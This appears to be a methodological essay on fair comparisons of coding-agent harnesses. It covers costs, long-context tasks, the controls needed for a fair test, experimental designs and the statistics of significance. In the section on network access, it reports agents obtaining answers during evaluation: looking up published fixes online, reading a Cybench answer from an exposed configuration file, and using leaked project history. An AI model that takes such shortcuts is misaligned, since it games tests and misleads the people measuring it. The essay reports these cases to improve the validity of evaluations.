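Harnesses can differ in cost even when their scores are nearly equal. On the hard tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 3.2 times as much per attempt with Claude Code, the most expensive harness, as with OpenCode, the cheapest, and 4 times as much in a second run. There was no clear difference in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the harnesses' costs were within 8% of each other.

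A harness with short instructions can still use many tokens if it takes more steps, because each step resends the growing history. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest instructions but used the most tokens, taking 141 steps where Claude Code took 104.

Vats and Golev report a much larger gap: OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Most of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. With Qwen, Goose reported about 28,000 tokens per solved task. Since it solved 48% of the tasks, that is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. Even mini-SWE-agent's first prompt in Liu and Han's tests was nearly twice that size, and later prompts are longer because they include the history.

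Goose's total therefore probably leaves out text it sent more than once, while OpenCode's total includes it. Vats and Golev argue that the ratio is safe because both harnesses report totals, but that holds only if the totals count the same things.

### What changes when the input is larger than the context window

Most of these results come from code repair, where an agent usually needs to read only a few files. Running out of context does less harm there than one might expect. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent overflowed the context window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks, but the other two harnesses also failed eight of those 11.

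To count the entries in a long OOLONG text, a model has to read nearly all of them. The harness determines whether the model gets the text as a file, whether code can send pieces of it to a model, and whether the instructions encourage the agent to do so. These choices matter more for some models than for others. In the original tests of recursive language models, Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell far more than GPT-5's when the model ran in OpenCode instead.

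One of the four kinds of task in the study by Wang and colleagues comes closer to long-context work. The agent must answer a question about a patient from files covering 70 to 100 conversations, which together exceed the context window. The harness accounted for 25% of the variance in scores on these tasks, about twice its average share, and the interaction between harness and model accounted for another 15%. GPT-OSS-120B answered 36% of the questions correctly in a harness called ZeroClaw and 80% in Claude Code. For the three models in the paper's main table, scores varied more across harnesses than across models, with a ratio of 1.45. These figures come from only 23 questions, so the exact shares are uncertain.

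Much of the harness's influence came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. Wang and colleagues compared the harnesses on the patient histories and on clinical calculations. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points, but the share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. Trouble delivering very long answers may also have hurt the coding agents on OOLONG-Pairs.

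The same team built a simple harness that let them turn off one feature at a time, and limited each prompt to about 65,000 tokens. Turning off summaries lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the patient histories from 88% to 76%. On long browser tasks, its score fell from 44% to about 5%, because the interaction history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 attempts. Without summaries, GPT-OSS-120B also did much worse on the browser tasks but slightly better on the patient histories. Liu and Han cite a similar result by Lewis, in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score with a window of only 20,000 tokens.

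The finding that good harnesses are nearly interchangeable probably doesn't apply to inputs too long for the context window. But the patient questions each have a short answer somewhere in the record, and none of these grids includes a task that requires counting thousands of items. On such a task, I would expect large differences between harnesses that can send every batch of entries to a model and those that can't, and much smaller differences among those that can.

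## What has to be held equal for a fair test?

Testing that expectation would take an experiment with agents that differ only in how they send text to a model. Published comparisons rarely come close to this, because two coding agents differ in dozens of settings and a results table shows few of them.

Which settings should match depends on the claim. To test a claim about a product, each agent should keep its own prompts, tools and compaction. To test a claim about a design feature, only that feature should differ. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) chose sensibly which settings to match in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, which compared seven general-purpose harnesses on 350 code repairs. Every harness got the same task prompt, starting files, time limit and scoring, but kept its own system prompt, tool descriptions, memory and stopping rule, because the test was comparing these.

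### The model, its effort setting and its helpers

A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and began serving V4.1-Flash under the old name, and Liu and Han treated the replacement as a separate model. In OpenCode, the old model solved 19 of their 45 hard tasks and the new one solved 27 in each of two runs. A tester who missed the switch could have credited the 18-percentage-point gain to a change in the harness. Testers can guard against this by recording the exact model release and alternating the two systems over the same days.

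Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it acts, also has to match, and matching labels may not be enough. When Liu and Han ran Qwen models locally, Claude Code sent the setting "xhigh", but the server ignored it. They measured how much reasoning the models wrote per step, which is a better check than comparing configuration files, and found that the amount in Claude Code was within 3% to 6% of the amount in OpenCode.

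Helper models matter most when they do the labeling. Suppose a text has 500 "location" entries, and one agent's helper misses 1% of them while the other's misses 2%. If neither helper wrongly labels other entries as "location", the counts are off by 5 and 10, and the answers score 0.24 and 0.06 under OOLONG's scoring rule. A small difference between the helpers would look like a large difference between the agents.

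### Token, time and money budgets

A test with a tight budget measures how quickly an agent uses it up. Liu and Han showed this when a token cutoff opened a 20-point gap between harnesses that had scored the same. An unequal budget doesn't always matter, though. With Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks, OpenCode had 5,760 seconds per attempt and Claude Code had 36,000. Twelve OpenCode attempts over two runs hit the limit. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode the longer limit, no attempts ran out of time, but its score rose only from 31 to 32 of 89.

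In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) had agents try to improve on the methods of recent AI papers. Their own agent got $10 and 12 hours per run, while Claude Code and Codex got $20 and 24 hours. Resuming their agent's best run on each task with another $10 and 12 hours didn't produce better results, so the smaller budget probably had little effect on its results.

It isn't obvious which quantity to equalize. Equal spending is useful for a buyer's comparison, but it depends on each company's prices. With equal time, how much an agent gets done depends on how busy the servers are. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested the effect of project instruction files with Claude Code capped at $6 per run and Codex at 120 turns. Turn counts weren't comparable between the two agents, because Codex logged one completed turn per session however much work it did.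 A filter based on turns discarded eight demanding tasks as trivial until Khatri switched to counting tool calls. The different caps don't affect the paper's main comparisons, which are within each agent.

Step limits are especially unsuitable for long-context work. Liu and Han's limit of 300 steps covered only the main conversation, so calls by subagents didn't count toward it. On an aggregation task, one agent could label 3,000 entries in a single step while another took 30 steps to label them in batches. I would set a generous limit on spending, check that few runs reach it, and report what each system spent.

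### Getting the task in and the answer out

The adapter is the code that gives a task to the agent and collects its answer. Zheng and colleagues tested how much it matters by running the harness OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 through two adapters. The minimal adapter required the model to write its code changes in a strict patch format, while the full one let the agent edit the files and then extracted the changes.

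| Adapter | Tasks solved | Patches that could not be applied |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 19.3% | 69.1% |
| Full | 71.2% | under 1.5% |

Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. Either way, the same model in the same harness gained more than 50 points. About 62% of the patches that applied with the minimal adapter solved the task, so most of the gap came from formatting.

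This matters for commercial baselines because the team proposing a new method usually writes the adapter for the product it hopes to beat, and a faulty adapter can make that product look worse than it is. The simplest safeguard is to report how many answers from each system were missing or unreadable.

How an agent receives its input can matter just as much. Claude Code's score rose from 0 to 84 when testers moved the documents from its prompt into a file. To compare what agents do once they have the text, testers should give them all the same file. If a method's advantage is that it offloads the text, they should also include a baseline that offloads it.

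An equal output limit can still favor one side. Zhang, Xu and colleagues capped every model's response at 4,096 tokens in all three of their harnesses, which is probably enough for most steps of a code repair. On OOLONG-Pairs, that cap would cut off an agent that has to write its long lists in a message, but not one that can use a program to save them to a file. Letting every system submit a file removes this problem.

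### Pinned releases

Many coding agents update themselves by default, so the harness can change partway through an experiment. To measure the effect of such updates, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*) ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent built for Qwen models, on 50 code repairs, twice each. They used the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, throughout.

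The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. I think chance explains much of this variation. The two runs of each release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, and at that rate the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 percentage points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue instead that the two runs agreed closely enough to rule out chance as the cause.

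The change in token use is much clearer. The average rose from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4, with rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool output to the model. It solved the same 26% of tasks but used 52% more tokens. The team also had to exclude one release because a bug had disabled most of its tools, which would have made it an easy baseline to beat.

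Liu and Han found a similar pattern in Claude Code. When both releases ran Opus 5, the current one solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks, while one from a year earlier solved 34 at 44% of the cost. The older release didn't turn on extended thinking by default, so changing the version also changed the reasoning setting. A fair test needs to record both the version and the reasoning setting, even when the version is fixed.

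Keeping a product on one version is difficult. Most of Liu and Han's own Claude Code runs used versions ranging from 2.1.259 to 2.1.273. They read the version from every scored attempt, so readers can at least see the range.

### Equal effort on prompts and settings

Researchers know their own system well and have a reason to keep improving it. Garikaparthi and colleagues write that harness comparisons are meaningful only under identical settings, including web search, budgets and prompts, and say they put significant effort into finding neutral conditions. They tuned their own agent on three development tasks that weren't in the test, which is good practice. For the comparison to be fair, the commercial agents need the same chance to be tuned.

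Under neutral conditions, Codex averaged 0.62 of the score reported in the original papers, and Claude Code averaged 0.24. But Codex ran GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code ran Opus 4.5, so the difference could still come from the models, the harnesses or both.

Testers can't always give both sides the same prompt either. Khatri added project instructions to Claude Code's system prompt, but had to put them in the user's message for Codex, which had no option for adding to the system prompt. The two models may give instructions in those places different weight.

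Testers could give each side the same number of rounds to improve its prompt on development texts, then freeze both prompts before the test, rather than insist on identical prompts. They should publish the prompts they tried. Ideally, someone who wants the commercial agent to win would tune its prompt.

The choice of tasks can also skew a comparison. Khatri picked four tasks because Codex solved them only some of the time, so a change could raise or lower its success rate. But of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were in this middle range for only one agent. Tasks chosen by running one agent may be too easy or too hard to reveal anything about another.

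### Tools, network access and answers within reach

Agents don't always need the same tools for a fair test. Opus 5 usually solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks in Claude Code. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools, it solved 36 and 37 in two runs, and without the command line it solved 34. But on aggregation tasks, a tool for sending entries to a model in bulk probably matters a great deal.

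Network access is more important because it can give an agent the answers. In Liu and Han's early attempts, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix 71% of the time, while Claude models did so in only 4 of 445 attempts. The DeepSeek and Qwen models succeeded in 96% of the attempts where they found the fix and 71% of those where they never used the network. If finding the fix caused that whole difference, it raised these models' average by about 18 points and hardly affected Claude's. A comparison between the models would have been badly biased even though they all had the same access.

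In late 2025, CAISI, the AI testing center at the US standards agency NIST, reported similar behavior in its tests. It searched logs from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must recover a secret string. It found three cases where GPT-5 got the answer online and one where o3 did, but none for the other models. On code repair, o3 used a newer version of the code to solve 2 of 498 tasks.

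CAISI's rates are far lower than Liu and Han's, perhaps because it tested older models and counted only successful solutions. CAISI also warns that its search may have missed cases. Both sets of results suggest that the benefit of open access depends on the model.

Testers need to remove any answers stored on the machine as well as block the internet. CAISI's agents found one Cybench answer in a configuration file that testers had left accessible. Zheng and colleagues discovered that many of their code-repair tasks came with the project's later history, including the fix. They removed that history and retested eight models in OpenClaw on 300 tasks. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. Each model was run once before the change and once after, so the 2-point drop could easily be chance, but the 8-point drop probably isn't. Claude models had rarely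 looked up fixes online in Liu and Han's runs, so a model that avoids one source of answers may still use another.

Cutting off the network can break an agent's tools. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it needs it, so its search tools failed offline. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenCode solved five fewer of the 45 hard tasks when the program was missing than when it was installed in advance, though the difference was only about two points on the larger set. A tester should run a few practice tasks offline to check that every tool still works.

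Some tasks need the web. Garikaparthi and colleagues limited search results to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses related to the papers their tasks came from. This is a reasonable compromise, but a blocklist only blocks the pages someone thought to include.

### Freshly generated tasks

New tasks with new answers keep a model from relying on answers it saw in training, which network controls can't do. Resampling trec_coarse wouldn't be enough, because each new text would draw on the same published questions and labels. After the runs, Volt's developers had to judge which answers looked memorized, and new entries would have avoided most of that work.

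LOCA-bench, the set of office tasks by Zeng and colleagues, shows how to produce new tasks with little effort. For the exam-schedule task, a program fills templates for courses, announcements and emails. The tester chooses the number of courses, how much information is in emails rather than on the course site, and how much irrelevant material to add. A new random seed creates a different set of exams, and a script supplies the correct answer.

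The generator also lets testers vary the length of the material without changing the task. The benchmark has 15 kinds of task at seven lengths, with five seeds for each combination. Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of material and 14.7% with 256,000. Since the instructions didn't change, most of that drop must come from the amount of material.

Zeng and colleagues released the seeds they used, so a future model could train on the same tasks. Later testers should therefore use new seeds. Because the templates are also public, a model could still learn how they work without having seen the answer to any particular task.

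Templates are another problem for aggregation tasks. If every complaint about a late delivery uses one of ten stock sentences, an agent can score well by counting the complaints with keywords, which is the shortcut the test was meant to expose. People, or a model whose output people check, would need to write the entries in varied language.

### Four experimental designs

**A fixed harness** runs several models in one harness. It gives a clean ranking of models, but only for that harness.

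**A two-by-two grid** runs two models in each of two harnesses, with the tasks, scoring and stopping rules unchanged. Four scores from Zheng and colleagues show why the extra runs are worthwhile:

| | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 62.8 | 81.7 |
| nanobot | 52.5 | 79.6 |
| **Hermes Agent's lead** | 10.3 | 2.1 |

The lead shrinks by 8.2 points when the model changes, which a test on either model alone would have hidden.

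**An ablation** adds or removes one feature while keeping the model and harness the same. Khatri compared agents with no project instructions, with the full instructions always in the prompt, and with reference files to read when needed. Claude Code solved 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its attempts, respectively, and Codex solved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. There is no sign in these results that the instructions improve correctness, but 15 to 17 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

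For two of the three code repositories, even this careful design changed both what the agent could read and when it read it, because the reference files were about 10 and 18 times as long as the original instructions. The three harnesses built by Zhang, Xu and colleagues have the same problem on a larger scale, and the team suggests changing one part at a time as a next step.

**A parent control** compares a modified system with the original software, using the same model for both. Volt lacks this control because it was not compared with unmodified OpenCode.

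Zheng and colleagues tested Meta-Harness, a method that automatically rewrites a harness to improve its score. The rewritten version of a harness called GenericAgent scored 2.8, 6.6 and 3.4 points higher than the original on the three models, but was still 7 to 18 points behind Hermes Agent. A method can therefore clearly improve a harness and still leave it behind other available software. The gains are also probably inflated, because Meta-Harness used feedback from the same tasks that determined its final score. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the result as a fair win.

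### The Harness Card

Readers can check these controls only if papers report them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent result come with a Harness Card, a short form covering seven parts of the harness. They filled one in for the Full harness from their own experiment:

| Part | What the card asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Computing environment, network access, time and step limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
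| Tools | Tool list, descriptions, error format | Task-relevant tools, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, old steps summarized, five retrieved passages |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping, retries, delegation | Three attempts, can return to an earlier state |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on outputs and final answers | Self-checks, output validation, detection of unusual behavior |
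| Governance | Permissions and human approval | Mostly limited to approved tools |

The card would be an easy improvement, since most of this information is already in configuration files. It would let readers spot differences that might explain the result, though it wouldn't make a comparison fair. For closed products, only the makers could fill in some fields, and outside testers would have to write "unknown".

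For long-context comparisons, I would add six items to the minimum list: the harness's release number, the reasoning effort, the helper models, the limit on each response, whether the input arrived in the prompt or in a file, and how the adapter collected the answer.

### A fair test of a map-style tool

LLM-Map, the Volt tool that sends each item in a list to a model, is a good example of how to combine the controls. The two questions are whether such a tool improves a coding agent's answers on an aggregation task, and whether any improvement explains a win over Claude Code.

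The task could use sets of 3,000 newly written customer messages, each about one of six kinds of problem. People label the messages, and the labels stay off the test machine. At about 40 tokens per message, a set comes to about 120,000 tokens. Each system answers questions about how many messages are of each kind, which kind is most common, and which customer complained most often about a particular problem.

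The test has five arms, all running Claude Opus 5.5. Liu and Han have already run this model through Anthropic's own interface in both OpenCode and Claude Code.

| Arm | System | How it gets the messages | Map tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base model | In the prompt | No |
| B | Parent harness: unmodified OpenCode | In a file | No |
| C | OpenCode plus the tool | In a file | Yes |
| D | Commercial agent: Claude Code | In a file | No |
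| E | Claude Code plus the tool | In a file | Yes |

The tester packages the map tool as a command-line program so both agents call the same code. The same small model labels messages, whether the tool or a subagent calls it. All arms use the same reasoning effort, and the tester pins both harnesses to fixed releases and turns off updates. The machine can reach only the model provider. The four coding agents save their answers to a file, while the base model's short answers fit in a message. Each arm answers the same questions several times, in mixed order, with a spending limit that few runs should reach.

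The tool's description will encourage an agent to judge every message separately, and that advice could help even without the tool. All five arms should therefore get the same instruction to classify every message by its meaning and not to rely on keywords. A second set of runs without that instruction would show the agents' default behavior.

Each contrast answers a different question:

| Contrast | What it shows |
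|---|---|
| B − A | What OpenCode adds to the model, including the effect of putting the text in a file |
| C − B | What the tool adds to its parent harness |
| D − B | How the two agents differ without the tool |
| E − D | What the tool adds to Claude Code |
| (C − B) − (E − D) | Whether the tool helps one agent more than the other |
| C − D | Whether the new system beats the commercial agent |

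Papers usually report only C − D. It equals (C − B) − (D − B), the tool's effect in OpenCode minus any lead Claude Code already had. Here are two invented sets of scores that give the same headline:

| Arm | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B: OpenCode | 66 | 75 |
| C: OpenCode plus the tool | 76 | 76 |
| D: Claude Code | 72 | 72 |
| E: Claude Code plus the tool | 77 | 73 |
| **New system's lead (C − D)** | 4 | 4 |

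In Outcome 1, the tool adds 10 points to OpenCode and 5 to Claude Code, which would be good evidence for the design. In Outcome 2, it adds one point to each, and OpenCode was already three points ahead without it. In either case, a paper could truthfully report a 4-point win over Claude Code without the tool.

Claude Code's dynamic workflows complicate arm D because they can already do much of what the map tool does. Customers can use them, so the main test should leave them on in both D and E. If E scored no higher than D, the tool might be useless, or Claude Code might already have an equivalent. Running D and E again with workflows off would help distinguish these two explanations. If the tool added 10 points only when workflows were off, the tool's design would be sound, but Claude Code's users would have little reason to switch.

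## How large must a difference be before it counts?

In both of those invented outcomes, the new system leads Claude Code by 4 points, but two equally good agents could easily finish 4 points apart by luck. The luck comes partly from which tasks the testers chose and partly from variation between runs, since the same configuration can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set that the testers could have asked. The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the average over that larger set. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, it is

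SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. At 72% on 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so this score is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 60% to 84%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

### How much one configuration varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary by chance between runs. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token). Each of the twelve configurations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness solved 21.4% of the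 tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. The standard deviation between runs, the typical distance from the average score, was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

The same pairing's results ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% even at a temperature of 0, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. They varied because rounding and the way servers group requests occasionally change a token, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that token. In two runs on one bug, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. In one run the agent then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists causes outside the model, including rate limits, timeouts and the rules for retrying a failed request.

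Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many times a tester must run each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. A difference counts as detected if the measured gap is statistically significant, meaning that equally good systems would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

| True difference (points) | Runs needed if the standard deviation is 0.7 | If it is 1.5 | If it is 1.8 |
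|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures are for 500 tasks. Random variation between runs shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would be about 4.7 on 50, the usual size of an OOLONG test at one length. Both harnesses in the study also kept the whole conversation rather than summarizing it. Whether a summary keeps a detail is partly luck, so coding agents may vary more on long inputs than they did here.

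Reruns repeat the same tasks, so by themselves they understate the uncertainty. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes benchmark papers that base their error bars only on repeated runs. The full variance, which is the standard error squared, has two parts:

total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance between runs

For example, the model DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, one of the twelve configurations, averaged 34.4% on 500 tasks, so the formula gives a standard error of 2.12 points for a single run. Its standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Squaring these gives a total variance of 4.51, of which 2.25 comes from differences between runs and the remaining 2.26 from the choice of tasks, so the two contributed about equally. Averaging ten runs would lower the standard error from 2.1 to 1.6 points, but even a thousand runs would leave it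 at 1.5, and lowering it further would require more tasks.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

If two systems answer different tasks, the uncertainty in both scores counts in full:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

When the standard errors are equal, this is 1.41 times the error of one score. If both systems answer the same tasks, some of the luck cancels, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The standard error of a paired difference is

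√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two systems' scores on individual tasks. After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang offers a rule of thumb: the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. That corresponds to an r of 0.5.

Pairing, which means comparing two models' results problem by problem, needs no extra test runs and can make smaller differences statistically significant. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different without pairing, and by about 8 with it. If the testers also average the scores of many answers to each problem, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

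For tasks with only two outcomes, solved or failed, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. It ignores every task on which the systems agree. Suppose they disagree on six tasks, and system A solves all six. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of all six favoring the same system would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. That is below the 5% threshold. If there were only five disagreements and A won them all, the result would be 0.063, which is not significant. A split of five to one gives 0.22.

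This makes small benchmarks very weak tests. On the 45 hard code repairs that Liu and Han used, two runs typically disagreed on about six tasks, so even if the same run solved all six, the difference would barely count. They calculate that a test of this size detects a true gap of 13 points only about half the time. At that rate of disagreement, no gap, however large, has an 80% chance of being detected. A test with 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 points.

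Even on the larger set, a single run can be misleading. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant within that run. Over both runs, its lead was 1.8 points, which was not significant. If Liu and Han had done only the second run, they would have reported a harness effect.

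McNemar's test doesn't work with OOLONG's partial credit, so testers should instead subtract one system's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences.

### How uncertain is Volt's lead?

Ehrlich and Blackman report no intervals or reruns for Volt's average lead of 4.5 points over Claude Code, or for its largest lead at a single length, 12.6 points at 512,000 tokens. They don't give the number of tasks either, but Bertsch and colleagues built trec_coarse with 50 questions at each length, and Alizadeh and colleagues used it that way. Suppose that Volt's test did too, that both agents scored near 72%, that each answer was simply right or wrong, and that the questions were independent. Without pairing, the standard error at one length is

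√(2 × 0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 9.0 points

and over the 400 questions at all eight lengths it is about 3.2 points. The table also shows the paired intervals that Wang's rule of thumb would give:

| Volt's lead | Points | 95% interval, unpaired | 95% interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 512,000 tokens | 12.6 | −5.0 to 30.2 | 0.2 to 25.0 |
| Average, after exclusions | 4.5 | −1.7 to 10.7 | 0.1 to 8.9 |
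| Average, all tasks | 2.3 | −3.9 to 8.5 | −2.1 to 6.7 |

Without pairing, the leads of 12.6 and 4.5 points are both about 1.4 standard errors, and equally good agents would finish at least that far apart about one time in six. With pairing, both leads are borderline significant. The 2.3-point lead over all tasks is far from significant with or without pairing, so even the paired result depends on which tasks Ehrlich and Blackman excluded.

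The 12.6-point gap is less impressive than it looks because it was the largest of eight. If the agents were equally good, a gap of at least 1.4 standard errors in either direction would appear at one or more lengths about three times in four. The standard error at 512,000 tokens was also probably larger than 9 points. Opus 4.6 alone scored below 20 on the longest texts, which puts both agents nearer 50 or 60 than 72, and scores in the middle of the range are the most uncertain.

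Partial credit would narrow the intervals slightly, since near misses make scores less extreme. In the results that Lumer, Paul and colleagues published for synthetic OOLONG, it lowered the standard error from about 2.8 points to 2.7.

Shared texts matter much more. The 50 questions at each length cover only two texts, so the whole test used 16 texts. If an agent mislabels many entries in one text, it may get several of that text's 25 questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. If Volt's leads on questions about the same text had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 1.8. The paired interval for the average lead would then run from about −4 to 13 points.

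The best evidence for Volt is that it led at all six lengths from 32,000 tokens up. If the agents were equally good, that would happen one time in 64. But 32,000 was chosen as the starting point after the results were in, and across all eight lengths, equally good agents would give Volt at least six wins about one time in seven. Volt does handle files above 25,000 tokens differently, so there is some reason to expect a change near that length. Volt was probably somewhat better on this benchmark, but the data can't rule out that the agents were equally good.

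### Recursive Agent Harnesses and a borrowed baseline

Lumer and colleagues do report an interval, and their lead over Codex is more than twice as large as Volt's over Claude Code. But they took Codex's score from another paper.

In their system, a parent agent writes a script that starts subagents in parallel, or calls them directly if there are five or fewer entries. Each subagent has file tools, a command line and web search, and can start further subagents, by default to a depth of three. The subagents can't see each other's work. They write their results to files, and the script combines them. A separate call to GPT-5 then reduces the output to an answer in the required format, and a program scores that answer.

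Lumer and colleagues tested the system on 199 synthetic OOLONG questions, spread evenly over 13 lengths from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. With GPT-5 in every role, it scored 81.36, which is 9.61 points higher than the 71.75 that Cao and colleagues reported for Codex with GPT-5. Lumer and colleagues give this gain a 95% interval of 4.2 to 14.8. They calculated the interval by bootstrap, drawing 199 scores at random from their own results, with repeats allowed, and averaging them, 10,000 times over.

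That interval covers only the luck in their own score. It treats 71.75 as exact, although Codex earned it on just 200 questions. The interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points for their system, and the formula for solved and failed tasks gives about 3.2 for Codex. Combining them,

√(2.7² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.2

and the 95% interval becomes 9.6 ± 8.2, or roughly 1 to 18 points. The gain is still statistically significant, but it could be very small. The same correction matters less for their 17-point lead over a recursive language model, where the interval is about 8 to 25.

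This calculation assumes that both samples came from the same pool of questions, which is doubtful. Lumer and colleagues say their sample came from the validation split, which has only two datasets, trec_coarse and another with two labels, apparently about spam. But Cao and colleagues published a trace from their own test in which Codex looked for sentence pairs labeled "contradiction", a label that fits neither dataset. If the Codex sample covered more of the benchmark, some of the 9.6 points could come from differences in question difficulty, which a confidence interval would not account for. The texts were also shorter in the Codex test, averaging 536,000 tokens compared with 629,000 in Lumer and colleagues' test, which should have helped Codex slightly.

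The scoring may also have differed. The main text of the Codex paper doesn't mention a separate model call to extract answers, so Codex may have lost points for correct answers in the wrong format. Lumer and colleagues say their system's raw answers were usually in the right format already, which suggests the extraction step added little to their score. That doesn't show how much it would have added to Codex's.

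The paper also contradicts itself about whether every run started subagents. If some runs didn't, the questions that the parent agent answered alone don't test the proposed method.

The claim of consistent gains at every length has a similar problem. With GPT-5, the system averaged about 93 on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, but scored 57.1 at 262,000, 53.3 at a million and 66.7 at 4 million. The last three scores are below Codex's overall average, but each rests on about 15 questions, and Codex's score at each length isn't available. We therefore can't tell from these results whether Codex was better on long texts, or which lengths the gain came from.

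Running Codex on the same 199 questions would have solved most of these problems. It would have cost about $39 at the $0.19 per question Cao and colleagues paid. By Wang's rule, the paired interval would have been about plus or minus 6 points, close to the one Lumer and colleagues published.

### Planning the test and reporting the result

Suppose each arm in the five-arm test of a map tool answers 400 questions once and scores near 75%. The paired standard error is then about 2.2 points, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors, or about 6 points. That is enough to detect a tool effect of 10 points, but the test would usually miss the 4-point lead over Claude Code. Detecting a 4-point difference takes about 920 questions. Detecting whether the tool helps one agent 5 points more than the other takes about 1,180, because that calculation combines the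 errors of four scores.

Those numbers assume independent questions. If questions about the same text had a correlation of 0.1, asking 25 per text would multiply the number of questions needed by 3.4, while asking five per text would multiply it by only 1.4. Writing more texts therefore helps more than asking more questions about each one.

Testers should run every system, including the baseline, at least twice. Wang found that random variation between runs usually contributes more to a paired difference than the choice of questions does, so repeating runs often helps a lot. Testers can also check their method by comparing two runs of the baseline as if they came from rival products, similar to a check in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If the method finds a significant difference between those runs, it probably finds them too easily in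 other comparisons too.

Papers should give an interval for the difference itself, calculated from paired scores grouped by text, because intervals for the separate scores can overlap even when the difference is significant. Published intervals are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. When a baseline comes from another paper, the calculation should include the baseline's error.

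A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two systems are equally good. To show that, testers have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, such as 5 points, and check whether the whole 90% interval falls within that limit. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the larger set, Liu and Han found Claude Code 2.9 points ahead of OpenCode, with an interval of −0.3 to 6.1. Because that interval includes zero but also extends past 5, it shows neither a difference nor a tie. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the interval was −1.8 to 1.4, which is good evidence that the two perform about equally with that model. Testers should set the limit before the test. Liu and Han started with 10 points and tightened it to 5 after seeing data, which at least made their claims harder to support.

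Papers that make many comparisons need a stricter threshold. If two equally good systems are compared in independent tests at eight lengths, there is about a one in three chance that they will differ significantly at one or more of them. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the eight p-values to be at most 0.05/8, the next at most 0.05/7, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, applies the correction to every pair of systems tested, which keeps authors from counting only the pairs they chose to report. With 50 questions per length and scores near 72%, the largest of eight gaps would have to be about 17 points to pass, even with pairing.

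## Do developers' own results hold up when others run the tests?

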